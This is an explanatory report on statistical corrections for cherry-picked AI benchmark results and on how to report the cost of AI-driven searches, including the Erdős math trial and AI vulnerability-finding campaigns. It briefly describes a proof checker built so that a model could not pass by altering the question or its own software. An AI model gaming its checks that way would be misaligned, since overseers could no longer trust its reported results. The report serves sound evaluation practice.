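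DeepSeek later gave an even lower figure, $294,000, for its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model it had already trained for V3, and the $294,000 covers only the additional training. The two published figures add up to about $5.9 million, which still excludes earlier research, staff and chip purchases.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that most of this went to experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. DeepSeek is a much smaller company and may have divided its spending differently. If final runs made up a fifth of its spending on research computing, a $5.6 million run would imply a total of $28 million.

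### When a narrow figure is the right one

A figure that excludes development can be useful to a reader who needs the marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit once the method exists. A company that wants to train a model by V3's published method does not have to repeat all of DeepSeek's experiments, so $5.6 million is a reasonable starting point for its budget. A government estimating what it takes to develop such a method needs the full cost, including development.

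The gap between the two shrinks as more people use the result. If development costs F, each further find costs m, and the system makes n finds, the average full cost is

m + F / n

Suppose the system in the 2% example cost $200,000 to develop and each find costs $3,550 including checks. With development included, the average cost per find would be $23,550 for ten finds and $3,750 for a thousand. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, so later users can avoid most of the original development cost. They will still have to pay to adapt the systems, which Zhang and colleagues note were built for large clusters of rented computers.

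This defence does not cover the $50 figure for one successful run. Someone who repeats DeepSeek's final training run with the same method and data can expect a similar model, but another $50 run in the hypothetical search would probably find nothing. The marginal cost of another find in that search is $3,550, even if the system itself is free.

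## Statistical corrections for selected results

Reporting the total cost of a search corrects the cost claim, but the score of the best of many versions is still too high. The best remedy is to test the winning version again. Readers can make a weaker correction from a full log of the trials, a count of them or a public table of results, and can make a useful calculation even if they know only the winner's lead over a rival. These methods apply to scores, whereas a confirmed software flaw needs only a full count of the runs and their cost.

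### Testing the winner again

The winning version won partly because error raised its score. On tasks that played no part in the choice, the error is new and as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the new score is right on average, even if nobody knows how many versions the developer tried.

In the earlier example of 27 equally good versions and a 500-question test, the highest-scoring version gets about 74%, although its true score is 70%. On 500 new questions, it would score 70% on average, with a standard error of about 2 points. The developer should publish only the second score, since averaging the two would keep half of the inflation.

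A retest of the winning version has to use new tasks as well as new runs. Rerunning it on the old questions removes the luck in its random choices, but a version that won because the questions happened to suit it will do well on them again. The new tasks also have to be as hard as the old ones, which a tester can check by giving both sets to a model that was not chosen for its score on the old set.

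The two GPT-6 Astra results on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 and $26,000, so a retest on a new set of games of the same size would cost about as much again, not counting the work of designing the games. Small leads are the most expensive to confirm. Suppose a model's true solve rate is 0.8 percentage points higher than a rival's 79%, and their results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5. A tester would need about 16,000 fresh tasks for an 80% chance of confirming the lead at the usual 5% level. With a correlation of 0.9, about 3,200 would be enough.

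A developer with no fresh tasks can split the old ones, choosing the best version on one half and scoring it on the other. With 250 questions in each half, the standard error of the published score rises from about 2 points to 2.9. Choosing on fewer questions also tends to select a worse version. If the 27 versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the version chosen on 500 questions is about 2.8 points better than the average version, but the version chosen on 250 is only about 2.3 points better.

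Fresh tasks can provide an independent check only once. If the developer dislikes the winning version's new score and tries the second-placed version on the same tasks, those tasks become part of the selection.

### When every trial is on record

Someone who wants to use a published method needs to know what score to expect from a smaller search than the original one. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed calculating this expected score from the scores of all the original trials, which the developer already has. They proposed it for searches over hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training a model, such as the size of the correction the model makes at each step.

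Suppose a developer has logged B trials and sorted their scores from the lowest, X(1), to the highest, X(B). The expected best score from n trials is then

Σ X(i) × [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n], summed over i from 1 to B

The term (i/B)^n is the probability that n random draws from the log all come from the lowest i scores. Subtracting ((i − 1)/B)^n gives the probability that the i-th lowest score is the highest drawn.

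If five trials scored 60, 62, 65, 66 and 72, the weights for n = 2 are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best score is 67.2. This formula assumes each score is put back before the next draw. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that its estimate is too low on average, and derives an unbiased formula that assumes scores are not put back. The table gives both results for the five trials.

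| Number of trials (n) | Expected best, 2019 formula | Expected best, unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| 3 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| 5 | 69.9 | 72.0 |

If a developer published only the 72, readers would expect 72 from a single trial, but the trials in the log average 65. If each trial is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the two formulas become the naive and the unbiased estimators of pass@k.

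The curve can change which method looks better. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two kinds of text classifier. The best neural network scored 40.5% and the best logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 39.8%. But logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials. Comparing the methods by number of trials also favors the network, because training it once took 39 seconds on a graphics chip, while training the simpler model took under two seconds on an ordinary processor.

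Dodge and colleagues also used such curves to estimate unreported effort. Their random search needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics chip, before its expected best score matched the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model. The original team may have needed fewer trials if its members had good intuitions about the settings. Outsiders rarely have a log of the trials, since only 10% of the 50 research papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled reported even the number of trials.

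Tang and colleagues showed, in simulations based on real results, that the bias can make the worse of two networks look better. With 25 trials, the 2019 formula did this on average for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. A common way of computing error margins, repeatedly resampling the logged trials, was also unreliable. With 50 logged trials, its 95% intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

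Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They agreed that the 2019 formula is biased but found that the unbiased formula varied more from one search to the next. In their simulation, the 2019 formula had a lower average squared error. It also picked the worse of two real classifiers less often. The unbiased formula is better for averaging many curves, and the 2019 formula is better for a single short log. With 100 trials, the two formulas gave nearly the same curve.

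Neither formula includes a margin of error, and with few trials that omission matters more than the choice between them. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) provides bands that contain the whole true curve with a stated probability, whatever the distribution of scores, but these bands can be very wide. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) describes a test in which such bands, built from 48 trials, were uninformative for budgets above eight trials. A method that assumed a particular mathematical shape for the best scores gave usable bands even beyond 48 trials, but it depends on that shape being right.

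The expected-best curve corrects for search effort but not for luck on the test. For the 27 equally good versions, it would rise from 70% for one trial to about 74% for 27, even though no version is better than the others. The curve correctly predicts what another developer would see after the same search on that test, but that developer would still need fresh tasks to learn how good the winner is. The formulas also require the trials to be independent random draws, so they don't apply when someone adjusts the settings after each result.

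### When the number of tries is known

A reader who knows how many versions a developer tried can require a larger lead before accepting that the best one beats its rival. A version that is no better than its rival has a 5% chance of leading by more than 1.64 standard errors. With 27 independent tries of such versions, the chance that at least one leads by that much is 1 − 0.95^27, or 75%.

The Šidák correction lowers the error rate allowed for each try until the rate for all of them together is 5%:

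error rate per try = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/27) = 0.19%

With 27 tries, the threshold for significance at the 5% level rises from 1.64 to about 2.90 standard errors. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by 27, gives almost the same threshold and is valid however the tries are related.

On the 500-question test, a version would have to beat a fixed target of 70% by 5.9 points after correction, instead of 3.4. If 27 versions are all truly equal to the target, the best one beats it by 4.1 points on average, which passes the ordinary test but not the corrected one. The stricter threshold also rejects more real improvements. A version with a true lead of 2.5 standard errors would pass the ordinary threshold about 80% of the time and the corrected one about 35% of the time.

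Related versions need a smaller correction because they offer fewer separate chances of a lucky result. If all 27 versions gave identical answers, they would all get the same score, and the threshold would stay at 1.64. Even unrelated versions have related leads when the developer compares them with the same rival, because an unluckily low score for the rival increases every lead.

Yang and Chen calculate the threshold for k equally related versions from the chance that the largest lead exceeds z standard errors when no version is truly better:

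P(largest lead > z) = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k]

H is the luck that all the leads share, drawn from a standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of that curve below x. For a given H, the rest of each version's luck is independent, so the k-th power is the chance that every lead stays below z. The correlation between two leads is

r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b))

where ρ_w is the correlation between two versions' scores and ρ_b the correlation between a version's score and the rival's. The table gives the thresholds for 27 versions when ρ_b is 0.5, about the average that Yang and Chen measured between models from different organisations.

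| Correlation between versions (ρ_w) | Threshold in standard errors | Independent tries with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 1 (identical copies) | 1.64 | 1 |

A lead that passes a higher threshold is evidence that at least one of the developer's versions beats the rival, though not necessarily the released one. The higher threshold doesn't produce a corrected score. The count of tries has to include every version whose score could have led to publication. A developer who tried 27 versions with three prompts each, and would have published the best combination, made 81 tries.

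### When only a public leaderboard is available

The researchers behind *SOTA or Luck?* estimate the leader's inflation from the leaderboard itself. Xu and colleagues need a table with one row for each task, one column for each entry and the entry's result in each cell. Their method is a form of the bootstrap, which treats the observed tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks the test might have contained. For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, it works as follows:

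1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Keep whole rows, so that every entry faces the same tasks.
2. Rank the entries on the drawn tasks and take the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.
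6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

In each round, the score on all 500 tasks stands in for the true ability, and the drawn tasks stand in for the test. The difference in step 3 is therefore a small-scale version of the winner's curse, and it can be calculated because both scores are known.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. It would underestimate how easily the order could have changed, because it treats the small gaps between the published scores as real when some are due to luck. Drawing fewer tasks adds enough noise to hide those small gaps, but drawing too few would hide real gaps as well. Xu and colleagues set the number drawn by raising the total number of tasks to the power 0.9, which gives 268 here. No theory fixes that exponent, but in their simulations with closely matched models, exponents from 0.4 to 0.9 worked about equally well.

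Two entries shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 with 79.2%. The method reduces both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. This correction is the average for the two tied places, and the estimate for first place alone is 1.12 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This is a good reason not to treat every new record as progress, although the comparison is rough because the estimate comes from the 2026 table and not from the entries each record-holder competed against.

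The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues group entries whose plausible ranks overlap, which puts 13 entries in the top group. On an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, they estimate an inflation of 3.86 points and cannot separate the top 19 of 81 models.

They checked the correction in their split-half test, using 200 random splits of each benchmark and estimating the inflation from the first half alone. The correction reduced the average gap between the winner's two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73, and the gap on SWE-bench Verified from 1.96 to 0.18.

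These are averages over many splits, and the correction helps much less for any single leader. In simulated benchmarks where the models' true scores were known, it cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical size of the error only from 1.97 points to 1.55. It can also overcorrect, as in the split test on the 50 airline tasks of the customer-service benchmark Tau2-Bench, where it turned an overstatement of 4.35 points into an understatement of 1.59. When one of two simulated models was 10 points better than the other, the winner's score was barely inflated, yet the method subtracted nearly 0.2 points.

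The method assumes the tasks are independent draws from the kind of work the test is meant to represent. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from one project may resemble each other. Redrawing whole projects instead of single tasks changed the estimate for first place only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, so this result doesn't depend much on the assumption.

The correction covers luck in the ranking of the listed entries. If a developer tested 27 versions in private and listed only the best, the other 26 are missing from the table, so the method cannot correct for luck in that choice. It also cannot correct for errors that stay the same whichever tasks it draws. For example, if a tenth of a test's questions reward a wrong answer, about a tenth of the questions in each draw will too.

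### When the number of tries is hidden

Readers seldom learn of private tests like Meta's, so they usually don't know how many versions to correct for. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions there could be with a lead still statistically significant. They take the size of the lead in standard errors and its correlation with the rival, assume a value for the similarity of the hidden versions, and find the largest k for which the formula above still gives a probability of 5% or less. Repeating this for different assumed similarities gives a sensitivity curve.

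The top entry on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led its rival by 2.61 standard errors, which is convincing if its developer tested only one version of the model. If the developer also tested hidden versions whose scores had correlations of at least 0.56, the lead would still be convincing with up to 17 of them. That calculation treats the standard error and the correlation with the rival as known, but both are estimated from the same test. Allowing for errors in these estimates reduces the limit from 17 to eight.

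The lead would remain statistically significant after correcting for 27 versions only if the similarity between versions were at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the stricter allowance. Yang and Chen measured 12 families of related public models. About half met the first requirement, and none met the second. These public families don't establish how similar a company's private versions are, so the result for this entry remains conditional. Some leads are significant regardless of how similar the versions are. For example, one entry on the leaderboard's second version had a lead of 3.01 standard errors, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 2.90 for 27 versions.

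The lowest similarity between any two versions matters, not the average. If a developer has 26 near-copies and one very different version, the average similarity is high, but the different version still gives the developer a second real chance of a lucky score.

Hidden versions hardly matter for most leads, because 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models that Yang and Chen audited lacked statistical support even before any correction. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what an ordinary test requires. The neighbouring models may still differ in quality, but the test could not distinguish them. Neighbours on a crowded list will usually have close scores, and larger gaps between models further apart on the same list may be well supported.

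Two of the three leads that passed the ordinary test failed when Yang and Chen assumed 27 versions with a correlation of 0.56. Their formula did not apply to the third lead because the rival was too similar to the entry, but that lead, at 3.26 standard errors, passed the Bonferroni threshold.

The answer also depends on which other questions or subjects the test could have included. When Yang and Chen let whole subjects vary in one of the component tests, instead of single questions, the top entry's lead shrank only from 2.61 to 2.53 standard errors. But the similarity between versions needed for the lead to hold up after correcting for 27 versions, without the stricter allowance, rose from 0.69 to 0.86.

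### When the developer tunes against the test

The corrections based on a count assume that the developer fixed the set of versions before seeing any scores. Xu and colleagues warn that making versions in response to scores can add a bias that the resampling method doesn't remove either.

In the earlier example, a developer tried 27 worthless changes, kept every one that happened to raise the score, and got a false gain of nearly 11 points. If the changes affect different questions, that gain is about 2.9 standard errors. A reader who counted 27 tries and applied the Šidák threshold of 2.90 would accept this false improvement about half the time, although the correction is meant to limit such errors to 5%.

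The count is wrong because each decision to keep or drop a change leads to a different finished version, so 27 decisions can lead to 2^27, or about 134 million, versions. If the developer had fixed the list of changes in advance, a Bonferroni correction for all of those versions would be valid, but its threshold would be about 6.2 standard errors, which hardly any real improvement would pass. Nobody could list the possible versions if the developer thought up each change after studying the previous result.

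A final test on fresh tasks avoids this difficulty, however many changes the developer made, because none of the earlier decisions could have depended on those tasks.

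## Planning and reporting a search so that others can judge it

Readers who correct a published score usually have to guess how many versions, runs or targets the author tried. An author can remove the need to guess by setting these numbers before the search starts and reporting every result afterwards.

In a 2026 lecture, Tao listed four faults in the evidence that AI can do research mathematics: unreported failures, missing costs, undisclosed help from human experts, and solutions that may already partly exist in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. They designed FrontierMath Erdős, their trial on open Erdős problems, to avoid these faults.

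### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Bloom chose the 68 problems in advance from the 652 on his website that were still open. Five models each made one attempt at every problem, using the same scaffold and no human help. The limit was $300 and 72 hours of working time. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The checker ran separately from the model and accepted only a proof or disproof of the original statement, so a model could not pass by altering the question or its own copy of the software.

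GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in attempts that cost $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. All 68 attempts together cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. If Astra's developer had published only the two successful attempts, readers might have concluded that Astra solves open problems for under $250.

Astra solved two problems that the other models did not, but this is weak evidence that it is better than they are. If two equally good models had different results on just two problems, both differences would favour the same model half the time. Astra's successes are less likely to be luck because it solved the two problems in all ten of its attempts. But the other models had only one attempt at each problem, and a model that could solve each one half the time would still fail at both a quarter of the time.

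The score probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than writing it for people. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, where OpenAI's model produced an 18-page disproof and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

### A third solution over the limit

Astra solved a third problem in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the scaffold calculated Astra's spending at an older model's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and the third solution had cost $405. If the researchers had not set a limit beforehand, they could have justified a score of either two or three.

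Excluding that solution did not fully correct the mistake. When Astra had spent $300, its budget display still showed about $140 left, so it may have paced its work differently than it would have with the correct figure. The $20,000 appears to be the run's cost if every attempt had stopped at $300. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, which implies a total of about $37,000, or roughly $12,000 for each of the three solutions. That is close enough to $10,000 that the conclusion hardly changes.

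### Two costs per solution

The researchers also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the scaffold. They report these separately.

| | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget run | 2 | About $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |

The first row is the fair comparison between models, since every model had the same chances. It is also a reasonable starting point for someone planning a single pass through a similar list with the same limits. The second row shows that persisting cost about $200,000 more and produced three more solutions, or about $67,000 each, because most of the money went on problems that Astra never solved. It made 172 attempts at 56 of those problems.

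With extra attempts included, Astra solved 5 of 68 problems, or 7%, and someone who wanted a higher score could report that figure. Epoch AI keeps the score at 3% because the extra attempts did not follow the fixed protocol and some problems got more of them than others. Neither cost-per-solution figure predicts how much it will cost to solve a particular problem. Astra solved one problem six times, at costs ranging from $47 to $271, while most of the others remained unsolved at every budget the researchers tried.

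OpenAI had announced solutions to ten other open problems in August. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, called this "a fantastic result for $2,000", but added that the price should include any failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model. The Erdős trial shows how large the cost of failed attempts can be.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Epoch AI lists them under three headings: the official runs, its own other attempts, and solutions from elsewhere. Many in the last group come from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The 17 solutions come from different systems with different budgets, so 25% isn't the success rate of any one system. Later models may learn published solutions in training, and a fair comparison will then have to leave those problems out.

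### One run on each of 7,000 entry points

Carlini and colleagues used a simpler design for their crash test on open-source projects, running each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview took full control of ten separate targets, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did not take full control of any.

Because the number of runs is public and the same for every model, readers can estimate success rates and compare models, which they couldn't do with only a count of ten successes. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 0.14% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07% to 0.26%. For each older model, no successes in 7,000 runs means a success rate below about 0.04% at 95% confidence. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good, all ten successes would come from Mythos Preview only about one time in a thousand. The ten successes were also on separate targets, so unlike the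 181 Firefox exploits, they don't depend on one or two convenient flaws.

Both models had the same number of runs, but their budgets may have differed. Carlini and colleagues give neither the cost of this test nor the limit on each run. If Opus 4.6's success rate were at the top of its plausible range, it would need about 3.3 times as many runs to produce ten successes. The test therefore cannot quite rule out that Opus 4.6 would do as well for the same money if its runs cost less than a third as much. With only one run per entry point, readers also cannot tell which targets Mythos Preview would take over every time and which it took over by luck. A few more runs on the ten targets would show the difference.

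Anthropic runs this test regularly. In September 2026, it reported that its newer model Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on the test than Claude Opus 5. A developer that keeps the same targets across models can't pick them to suit the newest model, although it can still tune its models to the test.

### What a hash proves

A security company cannot publish everything about a search while the flaws it found are still open to attack. The 15 hashes that Anthropic published in April 2026 partly solve this problem. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that gives the same string. If a document released later matches its hash, readers will know that Anthropic had it, unchanged, in April. Until then they know very little, and Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that the files could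 be empty.

They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. On 17 July, 101 days after the post appeared, it still showed only hashes for all 15 documents, including one for a flaw that had become public on the day of the post. The deadline for any flaw reported by the day of the post had passed by 20 August.

Anthropic's later and much larger ledger uses a different hash function, so it can't be used to check whether Anthropic met that deadline. Some of the flaws behind the April hashes have probably become public anyway. For example, the ledger's dashboard lists a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines. This flaw fits the description of one that Carlini and colleagues left unnamed, though only the April document could confirm the match.

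In June, Garrity found only 27 fixed flaws on the ledger and ten undisclosed ones that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). The FreeBSD flaw from the April post was missing. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had added that flaw to the dashboard and listed details for about 95 of the 230 official vulnerability records issued. The ledger by then held 7,349 hashes, so most of its contents were still sealed.

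According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each sealed document contains the flaw's location, instructions for reproducing it, and its severity ratings at the time of sealing. Anthropic therefore cannot quietly change a rating after a maintainer disagrees with it. But the document does not record how many runs the search took, how many failed or what they cost, so readers won't learn this even after every document has been unsealed. The commitment dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the document's hash. To prove that a document existed on a given date, a reader needs a copy of the ledger from that date.

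The ledger can also introduce its own selection effect. It covers 1,430 flaws that Claude rated high or critical and outside firms then reviewed, and the firms gave 96% of them one of those two ratings. In May, Anthropic reported on all the reviewed flaws that Claude had rated high or critical, and the firms had given one of those ratings to 69% of the flaws that turned out to be real. Claude's ratings may have improved, but the ledger also contains only flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones. Flaws that the firms rated lower may therefore be less likely to appear on it.

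Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, even when it withdraws the finding. If a developer applied the same rule to whole campaigns and published a hash of its plan before each search, readers could count the campaigns whose results never appeared, provided the developer registered all of them.

### Official guidance and preregistration

General standards for reporting such searches are still at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST has drafted practices for automated benchmark tests of language models (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls the practices voluntary, so NIST does not oblige developers to disclose their failed runs, budgets,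 selection rules or costs.

Another NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with margins of error. NIST demonstrates its statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases the method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Such methods help with noise in published results but can't recover results that an author left out.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluations published in July, does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of agents. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but refers readers to NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR for the additional problems agents raise, such as scaffold design. Its scope excludes long tasks that use tools, such as an automated search for vulnerabilities.

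Preregistration, which is common in medicine and psychology, addresses selection more directly. Researchers register a public plan before they collect data, so that readers can later compare it with the report. For an AI search, a useful plan would specify the targets, the number of runs, the limit on each run, the verifier, the main result to be reported and how interrupted runs will be handled. Adamczewski and Bloom, for example, state that they exclude attempts that ended in technical failures from their count of extra attempts.

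The Erdős trial comes close to preregistration. Its rules and first results appeared together on 1 September, so readers have to trust that the rules predate the first five models' results. For every model tested since then, the problems, limits and code were already public.

### Trade secrets, unpatched flaws and exploration

Developers have good reasons not to publish full logs. A log shows the prompts and tools that made a search work, which competitors could copy. It may also contain instructions for exploiting software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

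Neither reason applies strongly to totals. Anthropic disclosed that it made a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000, and this did not reveal how to exploit any unpatched flaw. Adding the number of false reports would have revealed little more. Some totals are risky, because attackers learn where to look if a developer announces that a named program has dozens of unrepaired flaws. The developer could then combine the figures for several programs, or wait until the maintainers have released their fixes. It could also publish a hash of the complete log immediately and the log itself later, with any trade secrets in a separate file.

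Outsiders have to take reported totals on trust. An independent reviewer could confirm the counts by reading the logs under a confidentiality agreement, without making the prompts public. This would cost money, so it makes more sense for a claim that a government or a large customer will rely on than for a blog post about one bug.

Researchers cannot plan all of their work. Someone who follows an unexpected lead may find something that a fixed plan would have missed, and Astra's $405 solution shows that a strict limit can exclude a real result. But a researcher can explore freely and still record each run and its cost. Adamczewski and Bloom did both planned and exploratory work and kept the results separate. Their extra attempts followed no fixed protocol, yet readers can calculate a cost per solution because the researchers published the total cost. Exploration becomes a problem when an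 author presents its best result as if it came from a planned test.

### A short reporting form

A developer could report the most important facts about a search on a one-page form. The table shows such a form filled in for the OpenBSD campaign, using the account by Carlini and colleagues.

| Item | Published | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | OpenBSD. Each run focused on one file, and the most promising files went first | Number of files covered, and the full list of other programs searched |
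| Runs | About 1,000 | Runs per file, and any interrupted runs |
| Stopping rule | None | Limit on each run, and why the campaign ended when it did |
| Scaffold | Mythos Preview in Claude Code, isolated from the internet | Exact settings |
| Hints | A general request to find a vulnerability. Claude ranked the files itself | Full wording of the prompt |
| Verifier | The agent tested its suspicions on the running program, and another Mythos Preview agent reviewed the reports. People checked reports before disclosure | Error rate of each check |
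| True and false finds | One flaw described as the most critical, and several dozen other findings | Exact number, severity, duplicates and false reports |
| Total cost | Under $20,000 | Exact total, and whether it includes ranking the files and reviewing the reports |
| Human hours | None | Time spent on preparation, checking and disclosure |

Carlini and colleagues published more than many developers do, including the number of runs and the total cost, which are enough to correct the $50 figure. The most serious omissions are the number of false reports and the hours people worked, because without them nobody can calculate what a confirmed flaw cost. Checking 60 reports, for example, at three hours each and $100 an hour, would have cost $18,000, almost as much as the search.
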